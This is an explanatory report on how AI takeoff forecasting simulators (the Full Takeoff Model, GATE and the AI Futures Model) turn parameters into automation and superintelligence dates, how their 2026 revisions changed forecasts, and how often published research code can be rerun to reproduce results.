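Davidson tried different settings and reports the results in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter post about the project. With the training requirement fixed, narrowing the gap enough to make takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. When the gap is small, AI good enough to help with research arrives late, so people do more of the earlier work without it. He also found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

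This makes the preset names easy to misread. Davidson calls parameter values "aggressive" if they make takeoff faster, but the aggressive value for the gap also makes full automation later. A user who loads the aggressive values to see an early date therefore also loads a gap value that delays it.

### How GATE turns investment into automation

*GATE* has three modules, for computing power, automation and the economy. In the first, investors can pay for research on chips, research on algorithms, or more chips. The growth rate of hardware efficiency is

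growth = *θ* × *I*^*λ* / *H*^*φ*,

where *H* is the computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year, *I* is yearly research spending and *θ* is a constant that makes the formula fit current growth. The default value of *λ* is 0.14, so doubling the spending raises growth by only about 10%. The exponent *φ* makes progress harder as chips improve. By default *λ*/*φ* is 5.2, which means that research spending growing at 5% a year can sustain hardware growth of about 26%.

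Algorithms follow the same formula with a ratio of 1.25. Another term slows growth to zero as each technology approaches a limit. The default limits are 100,000 times 2025 efficiency for chips and 10,000 times for algorithms. Epoch AI's documentation gives a plausible range of 100 to a trillion times for the algorithm limit, so that default is little more than a placeholder.

Buying chips quickly costs extra because factories and suppliers take time to expand. With the default settings, adding chips at a rate that would double the stock in a year costs ten times as much as it would without this friction. This multiple depends mainly on an exponent, which is 4 by default. The multiple falls to 4.3 with an exponent of 3 and rises to 24 with an exponent of 5, and Epoch AI considers both exponents reasonable.

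The automation module converts training compute into the share of tasks that are automated. Full automation needs about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a figure Epoch AI took roughly from Cotra's report. Below a threshold, more compute has no effect on automation. Above it, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The user sets the threshold as a fraction of the logarithmic distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and full automation. At the default of 55%, the threshold is about 4 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP.

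Defining the gap as a fraction is practical because the gap adjusts automatically when a user changes the requirement. Lowering the requirement to 10³¹ FLOP shrinks the gap in GATE from about 900,000 to about 800. In the Full Takeoff Model, a user who makes the same change but leaves the gap at 10,000 assumes, perhaps without noticing, that AI can automate 20% of tasks with 10²⁷ FLOP.

GATE also lets AI make up for insufficient training by using more computation when it does a task. Each hundredfold increase in this runtime computation replaces a tenfold increase in training, up to a 100,000-fold increase in runtime computation. With the default settings, AI can therefore do every task once training reaches 10³⁴ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the nominal requirement. But replacing one worker at the hardest task would then take 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times all the computing power available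 for running AI at the start of 2025. This amount falls as training continues.

In the third module, human and AI workers together supply *effective labour*. GATE combines the tasks with a CES function, as Davidson does, and calculates world output as

output = labour^0.65 × capital^0.35.

The result goes to consumption, ordinary capital or AI, and the loop starts again.

### Why solving for investment is different

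A program can run the Full Takeoff Model in one pass, because Davidson's rules already state how fast budgets will grow and each step depends only on the one before. But in GATE, the best amount to invest in 2025 depends on what AI will be worth ten years later, which depends in turn on how much people invest in the meantime. A program therefore has to solve for all the steps together.

GATE therefore uses a *social planner*, a hypothetical decision-maker who knows the whole future and chooses investment to maximise a typical household's lifetime benefit from consumption. Consumption counts for 5% less with each year of delay. The program starts with a trial path for the entire period and calculates the total benefit. It then finds small changes that would raise the total, adjusts the path, and repeats this many times. With thirty yearly steps and five choices in each, for instance, it would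 have to choose 150 numbers together. Epoch AI reduced the work by using algebra to derive some choices, such as how to divide labour and compute for running AI among tasks.

A user who changes a parameter in GATE should therefore expect a longer wait than with a model of similar size that runs once. The optimiser can also stop at a path that is not the best one. Epoch AI warns that results become unreliable for some parameter ranges. In its playground instructions, it recommends changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd, to see whether the result changes a lot. If a tiny change moves the date of full automation by years, the optimiser is probably the cause. This advice is sensible, but it leaves users to find the errors, and they will probably miss any that match their expectations because they are likely to check only surprising results.

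The Full Takeoff Model still calculates a result under extreme settings, but the result may imply that AI can already automate a large part of the economy. Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation rejected such cases, so playground users who enter similar values should check the first few years of the graph before the last few.

Perfect foresight also has strange consequences. With the default settings, GATE's planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. That is about a hundred times the $200 billion its documentation gives for spending on computing at the start of 2025. GATE's launch announcement calls this prediction unrealistic. Davidson's rules have the opposite flaw, since his investors raise their budgets at the same rate however profitable AI turns out to be. GATE seems better suited to estimating how much investment would be worthwhile under given assumptions.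 For forecasting what investors will do, explicit guesses about budgets are at least easier to compare with the news.

Users can make GATE's planner less certain about how much AI can automate. In Epoch AI's example, the planner gives a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes the halfway point, the planner splits the disproved 50% equally between the other two possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. Under ordinary probability theory, the ratio would stay at 30 to 20, which gives 60% and 40%, so the planner becomes slightly too optimistic about full automation. Automation in the simulation always reaches the highest limit on the planner's list of possibilities, however unlikely the planner thinks it is. The option therefore shows how doubt affects investment, and users who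 doubt that full automation is possible have to remove it from the list.

### What the default values have in common

The two models have similar defaults, partly because Epoch AI took several of them from Davidson.

| Input | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Return to hardware research | about 5 | 5.2 |
| Return to software research | 1.25 | 1.25 |
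| Substitution between tasks (*ρ*) | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| Initial doubling time of algorithms | 2.5 years | 16 months |
| Investment | fixed growth rates | optimiser |

If the models agree, their agreement is weak evidence, because both depend on Cotra's biological comparisons for the most important number and both assume much slower algorithmic progress than Epoch AI's later data showed. Davidson chose a conservative rate and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation two to five years closer.

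Epoch AI gives reasons for nearly every GATE default, which is more than most modellers do, but some of those reasons don't lead to the value it uses. For the return to software research, the documentation cites one study's estimates of between 0.5 and 3 and derives a value of 2 from another, but then uses 1.25 without further explanation. Cotra's compute requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. Five years of progress at GATE's own rate of 70% a year would divide the requirement by about 14. That factor is small compared with the parameter's range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, but the documentation should still mention the adjustment, and it doesn't.

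Some of the explanations also disagree with the formulas. The text on ordinary capital says that a country that invests as much in a year as its whole capital stock loses about 70% of the investment to friction, but under the formula it loses about 27%. The text on research spending describes a setting of 5 as a cut of one fifth, but the formula divides the spending by five. These are probably writing errors that do not affect the simulator's results, but a user who chose a setting from the text alone could get a very different scenario from the one they intended.

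### Changing one setting in GATE

Epoch AI planned to publish a sensitivity analysis of which parameters affect GATE's results most. From experience, its staff named the training requirement, the gap and the returns to research as the most influential. The documentation doesn't compare runs before and after changing any of these, but readers can use its formulas to calculate one part of the loop by hand.

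Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks and there is unlimited computing power to run it, while capital stays fixed. The gain in output depends on *ρ*, which Epoch AI puts at −0.65, with a range from −0.2 to −5. The gain also depends on whether people can move to the remaining tasks. GATE has an option for this with two extreme settings, perfect movement and none.

| *ρ* | Output if workers move freely | Output if no one moves |
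|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14.9 times | 9.5 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| −5 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

Automating half the economy's tasks makes the world about fifteen times richer at one end of Epoch AI's range, and about 10% richer at the other end with no movement of labour. A full run would give different numbers, because the planner would build more capital and computing power would be limited. Still, GATE's headline result, that growth could reach two to twenty times its historical rate of about 3%, depends heavily on a parameter that few people have an opinion about.

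Neither simulator is a good guide to what happens after full automation. In GATE, the only purpose of training is to automate more tasks, so the planner stops training AI once there are none left. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AI can do every cognitive task, mainly because so many AI researchers could then work on algorithms. In the playground, the software curve becomes almost vertical. In 2025 he and three economists presented a "software-hardware model of AI", which starts from the idea that automating AI research might be enough on its own to set off very fast progress (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025).

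### What users see, and what they can keep

The Full Takeoff Model's playground has a box for each parameter, with Davidson's reasons for his preferred value, and a preset that loads all his best guesses. It shows one run at a time, as graphs and summary tables. The Monte Carlo results are on a separate page, along with a version for the lower training requirement, a ranking of the parameters and a comparison of scenarios. Epoch AI recommends the Monte Carlo page as the best summary of what is plausible under the model. But those results use Davidson's ranges, so users who enter their own numbers get a single run with no estimate of its uncertainty.

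Users have to run the code to get a distribution of their own. Following the instructions in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository, they copy an online spreadsheet, enter conservative, best-guess and aggressive values for each parameter, and give the program the link. Separate commands run the model once, test one parameter or run a Monte Carlo simulation. The spreadsheet also records the values, so other people can open it and run the model with them. Epoch AI's announcements and instructions don't mention a way to save or share settings in either playground.

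The repository opens with the words "Work in progress! I don't recommend looking at the code right now", and it has no numbered releases. Davidson's report describes the conservative and aggressive values as the limits of what the program can draw for most parameters, but the repository describes them as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves a tenth of the draws outside them. The repository's method would give wider tails with the same spreadsheet, and a user would have to read the code to find out which method the program uses.

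GATE's documentation lists 35 parameters in three groups, covering AI and computing, research, and general economics. Users can also switch on investor doubt, fixed labour, or underinvestment in research whose benefits partly go to others. The paper's abstract also mentions "policy interventions", but its overview describes taxes, subsidies and labour regulation as things a researcher could add. GATE shows a single run for each set of parameter values, rather than a distribution of outcomes. Epoch AI asks readers to treat the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as its forecasts.

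It is unclear whether the GATE playground or takeoffspeeds.com, the playground for the Full Takeoff Model, is still online. One copy of the GATE documentation includes an invitation to use the playground, while another mentions the interactive version only in the credits. Neither copy is dated. If the second is later, Epoch AI may have withdrawn the playground or just rewritten the page. If both playgrounds are gone, the Full Takeoff Model is easier to keep using, because anyone who can get the old code to run can still enter new numbers. GATE's users would have the equations and default values, but they would need to write their own optimiser unless Epoch AI has released its code somewhere.

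## How does the AI Futures Model let readers make their own forecast?

The AI Futures Project launched the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. The model relies on the trend in time horizons because the modellers considered it better evidence than the brain comparisons behind the Full Takeoff Model and GATE. Visitors to the model's website can replace the modellers' numbers with their own.

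The model simulates software research at one leading AI company. The modellers supply the growth of the company's computing power and staff for each year. Unlike the two earlier simulators, the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy, so the modellers later adjust their forecasts to account for them.

### One loop with three stages

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that its simulation uses the same formulas in all three stages, which are the periods between milestones.

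1. The program multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute.
2. It converts effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and adds up the work of human and AI coders.
3. It combines this coding labour with the company's computing power for experiments, which gives the rate at which the company can run experiments.
4. It multiplies that rate by *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The product is research effort.
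5. It uses research effort to raise software efficiency, and the loop starts again.

In the last step, if *S* is software efficiency,

growth rate of *S* = research effort / *S*^*β*,

where *β* sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the program works out how much was behind each of METR's time horizon measurements, then extends the trend until the horizon is long enough. The result depends mainly on three parameters:

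- The *present doubling time* of the time horizon has the most data behind it. Lifland's median was 5.5 months, which is slower than the recent trend.
- The *doubling difficulty growth factor* is the length of each doubling relative to the one before. Below 1, doublings get faster and faster. The authors prefer such a value because they expect AI to outperform people eventually at coding tasks of any length, which a steady exponential would never reach.
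- The *required time horizon* is a judgment. Kokotajlo wondered whether a month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Lifland's value was about 125 years, and Kokotajlo's was lower.

A simplified calculation shows how the last two interact. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and a working year has 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take 5.5 × (1 − *k*^*n*)/(1 − *k*) months. It takes about seven doublings to reach a one-month horizon and about 18 to reach 125 years.

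| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 2.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 100% | 3.4 years | 8.2 years |

Requiring a time horizon of 125 years instead of one month adds almost five years to the forecast if doublings don't speed up, but less than a year and a half if each doubling takes 90% as long as the last. People who disagree about the required horizon should therefore first check whether they agree about the growth factor.

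The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research, so its dates differ, but it is just as sensitive. With Kokotajlo's other values, a steady exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The delay was only one year, to 2030, if he also used the doubling time of about four months that recent systems had shown. One visitor who switched to a steady exponential, apparently with Lifland's values, got 2042.

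Once the program has the effective compute for an Automated Coder, it draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve must match the authors' estimate of how much AI speeds up coders today and reach 100% at the effective compute for an Automated Coder. By default it would level off at 105%, because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach 100%. METR's Thomas Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

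### Automating research taste

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), which makes all human AI researchers obsolete. The stage's length depends on how much faster research goes once AI does all the coding, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves.

Adding coders speeds up research only to a limited extent. With the default settings, a hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as much labour, because people and AIs working in parallel get in each other's way or wait for each other. Every experiment also needs computing power, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a limited amount. The modellers' 90% range for that amount is 2 to 201 times, so any single figure is mostly a guess.

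Research taste is measured relative to human researchers. The median researcher has a taste of 1. In Lifland's original settings, the best researcher in a thousand had a taste of 3.7, so each experiment they chose was worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. AI replaces researchers as it overtakes them, starting with those with the least taste, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and then quickly.

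Some evidence for the speed of this climb comes from how quickly AI systems moved through the human range on other measures. The modellers also asked twelve people how much researchers differ in taste. The answers roughly fitted the scale, though the modellers warned against relying on so small a survey. Beyond the human range, the scale is an extrapolation. The best researcher in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so an AI at three times that distance would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. Nobody knows whether experiments can be fifty times better chosen than a typical researcher's, but the model slows the growth of taste as it nears an assumed upper limit.

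Kwa left research taste out of his eight-parameter model, which saved about six parameters. He regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves. His model can therefore forecast when research becomes automated, but he doesn't use it to forecast takeoff.

### After the last human researcher

The third stage covers AI that improves itself without human help. Its main milestones are *TED-AI* (top-human-expert-dominating AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and *artificial superintelligence* (ASI). The gap between an ASI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Both milestones concern general abilities, which the program derives only very roughly from AI's research abilities.

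The modellers ask whether progress would accelerate if nothing but research taste improved. They call this a *taste-only singularity*, and the formula above gives the condition for it. Suppose that taste grows in proportion to *S*^*m*. With a fixed rate of experiments, the growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*), so progress speeds up if *m* is larger than *β*. Each doubling of taste takes

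2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's medians in December were 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, which gives 1.2. Each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not produce an explosion. Computing power also keeps growing, however, so superintelligence still arrives in many of these runs.

The uncertainty is large. According to the AI Futures Project, successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, and in 17% each doubling took less than 70% as long as the one before. Some runs went from SAR to ASI within months, while in others progress stalled until the company got more chips.

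Lifland's and Kokotajlo's presets differ enough to change the median case. For the rate at which AI climbs the taste scale, Lifland had a median of 2.1 before August 2026 and Kokotajlo had 3. *m* is proportional to this rate, so a visitor who moved only this slider from Lifland's value to Kokotajlo's would raise Lifland's December *m* to 0.354. That is above his *β*, so progress would accelerate from taste alone.

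### What a visitor can do

The website has five sliders for the parameters that affect the results most. The other parameters are in an advanced section, along with checkboxes that switch off parts of the model. A visitor can start from an author's preset, change any of the values and see a new run about a second later. An interactive diagram links to explanations of each part. But early users found the model hard to follow, because many equations were hidden in drop-down sections and there was no single list of them.

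Moving a slider produces one run. A separate forecast page shows the Monte Carlo distributions next to the authors' all-things-considered forecasts, with expandable notes explaining each adjustment. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that a run with median parameters need not match the Monte Carlo median. If a reader changes one slider and compares the new date with the forecast page, the difference may therefore combine the slider's effect with this mismatch. Comparing the run with another single run is safer.

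Soon after the launch, a visitor noticed that the growth factor for coding also affected takeoff. Raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from Automated Coder to ASI from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers suspected that a later takeoff was slower only because computing power would be growing more slowly by then. To test this, the modeller first set the growth factor to 0.99, which gave an Automated Coder in January 2040 and ASI in March 2044. The modeller then restored the factor and raised the present doubling time to 9.5 months, which gave December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four years and two months both times, which fitted the explanation. But the modeller later realised that both sliders also change how steeply coding automation rises, so the test could not show which cause mattered more. Anyone with a browser could have run the same test, but they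 would have needed to know the equations to see the problem with it.

Saved forecasts have their own links. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues linked to Kokotajlo's August forecast on a page with his name and the date in its address, already set to show the SAR milestone. The AI Futures Project's home page shows the team's distributions for the Automated Coder and lets readers share a forecast or import one from a file. Readers can import a curve that no slider setting would produce, but it won't include the reasoning behind it.

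A reader complained on the AI Futures Project's blog that well-educated friends gave up on the site at once because of the acronyms. One of the authors replied that the model was for a narrower audience than *AI 2027*.

It is less clear whether visitors can obtain and reuse the model's code. The simulation runs in Python on a remote server, so the browser never receives the program. The launch post gives no repository or licence for it, although the project published the code of its April 2025 timelines model. Even if the newer code is public somewhere, whether visitors may reuse it depends on its licence.

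### What the authors add to the output

Each author publishes an all-things-considered forecast next to the model's output. The two can differ a lot, as Lifland's adjustments from the winter of 2025–26 show.

| Lifland's forecast | Model output | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| TED-AI, median | about mid-2036 | January 2035 |
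| Automated Coder to ASI in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated Coder to ASI in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

To allow for mistakes and scarce data, he moved his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, but he moved his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project explains that he thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI's help with chip research and the automation of the wider economy. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to turn to research that needs less computing power. Together, the shifts in his medians cut the gap between them from about five and a half years to two and a half.

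Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence would still not exist in 2050. The model's dates were later than his intuition suggested, but he mostly deferred to the model. He also said that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months. Readers can't assess that information themselves, so they can do little with it except decide how far to trust him.

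Brendan Halstead, who joined as a forecaster in August 2026, turned some of his adjustments into rules. He represented faster chip production by giving each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He represented unknown delays by giving a quarter of the simulations a minimum takeoff length of six months. Other people could copy or change these rules, which makes them more useful than a curve drawn by eye.

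There is a reasonable case for adjusting the model's forecast. When the project's earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland's own median was 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He allowed less for unknown mistakes in the new model because the team had tested it better. But the idea that such mistakes make forecasts too early is a guess. If the project's November 2026 forecasts are right, adding a year and a half made his December forecast worse.

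### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026, after three months of new evidence, the AI Futures Project moved both authors' median forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half.

The August update changed the model more than the dates. Lifland and colleagues were dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives, and each author now assigns weights to the three methods. In the uplift version, a user enters today's speed-up and how fast it is growing. The program then fits the automation curve to both and calculates the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding.

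Uplift gets the most weight, but the estimates of it are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up at 1.25-fold and, seven months later, at fourfold. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. In the three-parameter version of the model, the Automated Coder would arrive within nine months instead of 21 if the doubling time were two months.

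The revenue method uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue at the leading company had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The method's input for current revenue growth is five to seven times a year, which allows for an expected slowdown.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him slightly more confident. He had chosen the parameters before anybody calculated the results, but he chose them for all three methods and already had a settled view. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing beliefs. The agreement would be more impressive if three people had each worked on one method without seeing the others.

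Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier because of a separate check. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Two other changes in August affected takeoff. In the program, a company must now train a new system before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and of how much better the top researchers are than the median. If his other values had stayed at their December medians, each doubling of taste would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%.

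Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI development will go as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some forecasters had assumed this, while the supplementary materials implied an allowance for government intervention and other slowdowns. A reader who expects governments to slow AI development should therefore expect later dates than the site shows, even if they agree with every parameter.

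### The update of November 2026

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues used as the speed-up from AI. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2029, at least a year later than the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

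In August, uplift was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. By November it was five months ahead, which suggests that estimates of uplift are still unstable, even if AI really did speed up. Outsiders also can't check all the evidence. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue.

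Other forecasters disagreed about how far to move their forecasts. The blogger thezvi thought the change was in the right direction in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but put the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real tasks than forecasts based on time horizons imply, and that the gap is growing. His criticism applies most directly to the original version of the model and less to the uplift version, but he and METR looked at different companies, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because it had published less detail. Comparable measurements from all three companies would do more to settle the disagreement than another change to the model.

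### Could a visitor tell what had changed?

The August revisions are of several kinds, and some are much easier to see on the website than others.

| Revision | Kind of change | What a visitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift and revenue as alternatives to time horizon | Structure | A new drop-down menu, which also lets the visitor go back to time horizon |
| Training before software improvements take effect | Structure | Slower takeoff with the same settings |
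| Lifland's higher estimates for research taste | Input | Different values in his preset |
| Kokotajlo's shift of one month | Judgment | A gap between his forecast and the model's output |
| Fastest feasible pace | The event that the authors forecast | Only the wording |

A visitor who saved an old preset could enter it again and see whether the date had moved. If it had, the visitor would know that the program had changed, but not which part. The August update also corrected an approximation that had made some dates too early, and the visitor could not separate the effect of that correction from the effects of the other structural changes. The blog posts explain all this, so a visitor who wants to understand a new date has to read them as well as the site.

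When the project replaced its earlier timelines model, it broke down the causes of a five-year delay in the median-parameter run. About three years came from changes to the rules for research and automation, one from new parameter estimates, and one from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. A visitor would need both versions of the program to break down a later update in the same way.

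## Can someone else run the code and get the same numbers?

To find out why a forecast changed, a reader needs to be able to run both the old program and the new one. Published research code often fails to run. Three large studies have measured how often, though none of them was about AI forecasting. Each study gives several percentages, depending on which files count as attempts and whether the code has to reproduce the original output or only finish running.

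### How often published code runs

Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, collected about 1.45 million notebooks from the code-sharing website GitHub. Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, splits code into blocks called cells and numbers each cell when somebody runs it. After removing duplicates, the researchers selected the 863,878 Python notebooks whose cell numbers showed a single possible order for running them, and tried to run each in that order with a five-minute limit. Of these, 208,323 (24.11%) finished without an error, and 34,836 (4.03%) also produced the output stored in the file.

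Both percentages are shares of all 863,878 notebooks, including about 75,000 that never started because the software they needed would not install. Of the notebooks that finished, 16.7% gave the same output. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* mistakenly gives 4.03% as the share of finished notebooks, which makes matching output look about a quarter as common as it was.

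The sample also includes many files that nobody meant to preserve. More than a fifth of the unique notebooks contained words such as "homework" or "course". In a thread of the same title on the Jupyter forum, a user objected that the researchers ran the cells in their numbered order instead of restarting and running them from top to bottom. The user also noted that the researchers had defined "same" output very strictly.

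*Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) covers notebooks linked to published papers, so homework is less of a concern in its sample. Samuel and Mietchen found 27,271 notebooks through 3,467 papers and tried to run 15,817 that were written in Python. The required software installed for 10,388 of these. Only 1,203 then ran without an error, and 879 of those gave results identical to the original ones.

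In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested code written in the statistical language R from Harvard Dataverse, an archive where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. The study's 2021 preprint covers 9,078 R files from 2,109 deposits. The researchers tried three versions of R, allowed up to an hour per file, and counted a file as a success if it ran under any version. In the first round, 952 files ran, 2,878 failed and 3,829 reached the time limit. The reported success rate of 25% excludes the files that reached the limit. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 12%.

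In a second round, a program first corrected some common faults in the code, and the success rate rose to 40%. According to the preprint's abstract, 56% of files still crashed, but its table implies 60%. In the table, 56% is the *success* rate if a pass in either round counts, so the abstract probably uses the wrong number.

| Code | Attempts counted | Ran without error | Gave the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
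| GitHub notebooks | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Biomedical notebooks | 15,817 | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| R files, unchanged | 3,830 | 25% | No rate |
| R files, corrected by program | 3,695 | 40% | No rate |

Trisovic and colleagues compared outputs for three deposits, chosen at random from the 127 in which every file ran. One gave nearly identical logs, with differences in some decimal digits. Another printed its results but couldn't save its plot, and the third printed its estimates without errors. This is mildly encouraging, but three deposits are far too few to estimate how often outputs match.

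The biomedical notebooks were less likely to run than the GitHub ones, but 73% of those that ran gave identical results. This may be because scientists tidy up code that accompanies a paper. The two studies also prepared the software differently, so the comparison is rough.

Automatic tests also stop sooner than a person would. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), researchers ran 19 notebooks by hand, reading the documentation, downloading the data and troubleshooting errors as a scientist would. Someone working this way depends on the author's explanations, but 29% of the scientific notebooks had no explanatory text.

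### Why code stops working, and what prevents it

The simplest cause is missing data. An author may forget to upload a file or lack permission to share it. The author should archive the data with the code if possible, or at least say what is missing and how to get it. A program also fails to find its data if the author wrote a full path such as "C:/Users/anna/model/chips.csv", which exists only on the author's computer. A relative path, which starts from the project's folder, still works when the folder is copied to another computer. Missing files and bad paths together stopped 12.6% of the notebooks that Pimentel and colleagues tried to run.

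Missing libraries caused more failures. A *library* is a package of code that other programs use, and even a short script may need several. Samuel and Mietchen installed everything the notebooks' authors had listed, but many of the lists were evidently incomplete, and 6,588 of the 10,388 notebooks still failed because a library was missing or would not load.

An unrecorded version can cause as much trouble as a missing library, because developers change how their libraries work. R installs the newest version of a library by default, so an old script may get versions its author never used. Trisovic and colleagues found that R 3.2, released in 2015, worked best on deposits from 2016 and 2017 and less well on later ones. A *lock file* prevents this problem by recording the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries need. A *container* packages the code with its libraries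 and most of the operating system's software, so the program runs with the same software on another machine. Authors can test a lock file or container by running the code on a clean system, because a library already installed on their own computers can hide an omission.

Notebooks have a problem of their own, because people can run cells in any order and as often as they like. Suppose the toy model's author writes a cell that cuts yearly growth by 10% to allow for a chip shortage, and accidentally runs it twice. Growth falls from 4 to 3.24 instead of 3.6. The saved notebook puts the milestone 5.9 years away, but anyone who runs each cell once gets 5.4, and nothing in the code looks wrong. Among notebooks with a clear running order, Pimentel and colleagues found that 36% had cells out of order and 77% had gaps in the numbering, a sign that somebody had rerun or deleted cells. The author can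 prevent the mismatch by restarting the notebook and running it from top to bottom before publishing.

If a Monte Carlo simulation has no fixed seed, a strict comparison will count nearly every rerun as a failure, even when everything else works. Recording the seed solves this only while the program uses its random draws in the same order. If the modeller adds a parameter, the same seed may assign different draws to all the other parameters.

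Code can also depend on services that other people run. Samuel and Mietchen found that 122 of the GitHub repositories mentioned in papers were no longer accessible. Some notebooks kept sending failed web requests for days, and the researchers had to exclude them. A service that still works can cause a less noticeable problem by returning new data. The Full Takeoff Model's program reads its parameters from an online spreadsheet, so anyone who edits that spreadsheet changes the result for everyone who uses the same link. The remedy is to store a dated copy of everything the program downloads and have the program read that copy.

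Samuel and Mietchen ran into several of these problems themselves. When they repeated their 2021 study in 2023, they had to fix outdated functions, incompatible software and conflicts between libraries in their own code. Even people who study reproducibility can't expect a program to run unchanged after two years.

### How far two runs can differ by chance

When two Monte Carlo runs give different medians, the reader has to decide whether the difference is meaningful. Suppose a model's arrival times follow a *lognormal distribution*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median *m* is 4 years from now and the standard deviation *σ* of the natural logarithm is 0.8, about 80% of arrivals fall between 1.4 and 11.2 years from now.

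The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from one simulation to the next. For the median of *n* runs it is about

1 / (2 × *f* × √*n*),

where *f* is the height of the distribution's curve at the median. For a lognormal distribution *f* is 1/(*m* × *σ* × √(2π)), so the standard error is

*m* × *σ* × √(π/2) / √*n* = 4 × 0.8 × 1.253 / √*n* ≈ 4.0 / √*n* years.

The difference between two independent simulations includes the chance variation of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single simulation. Only one pair in twenty would differ by more than 1.96 of these standard errors.

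| Runs in each simulation | Standard error of one median | Difference that chance exceeds in one pair out of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| 10,000 | half a month | 1.3 months |

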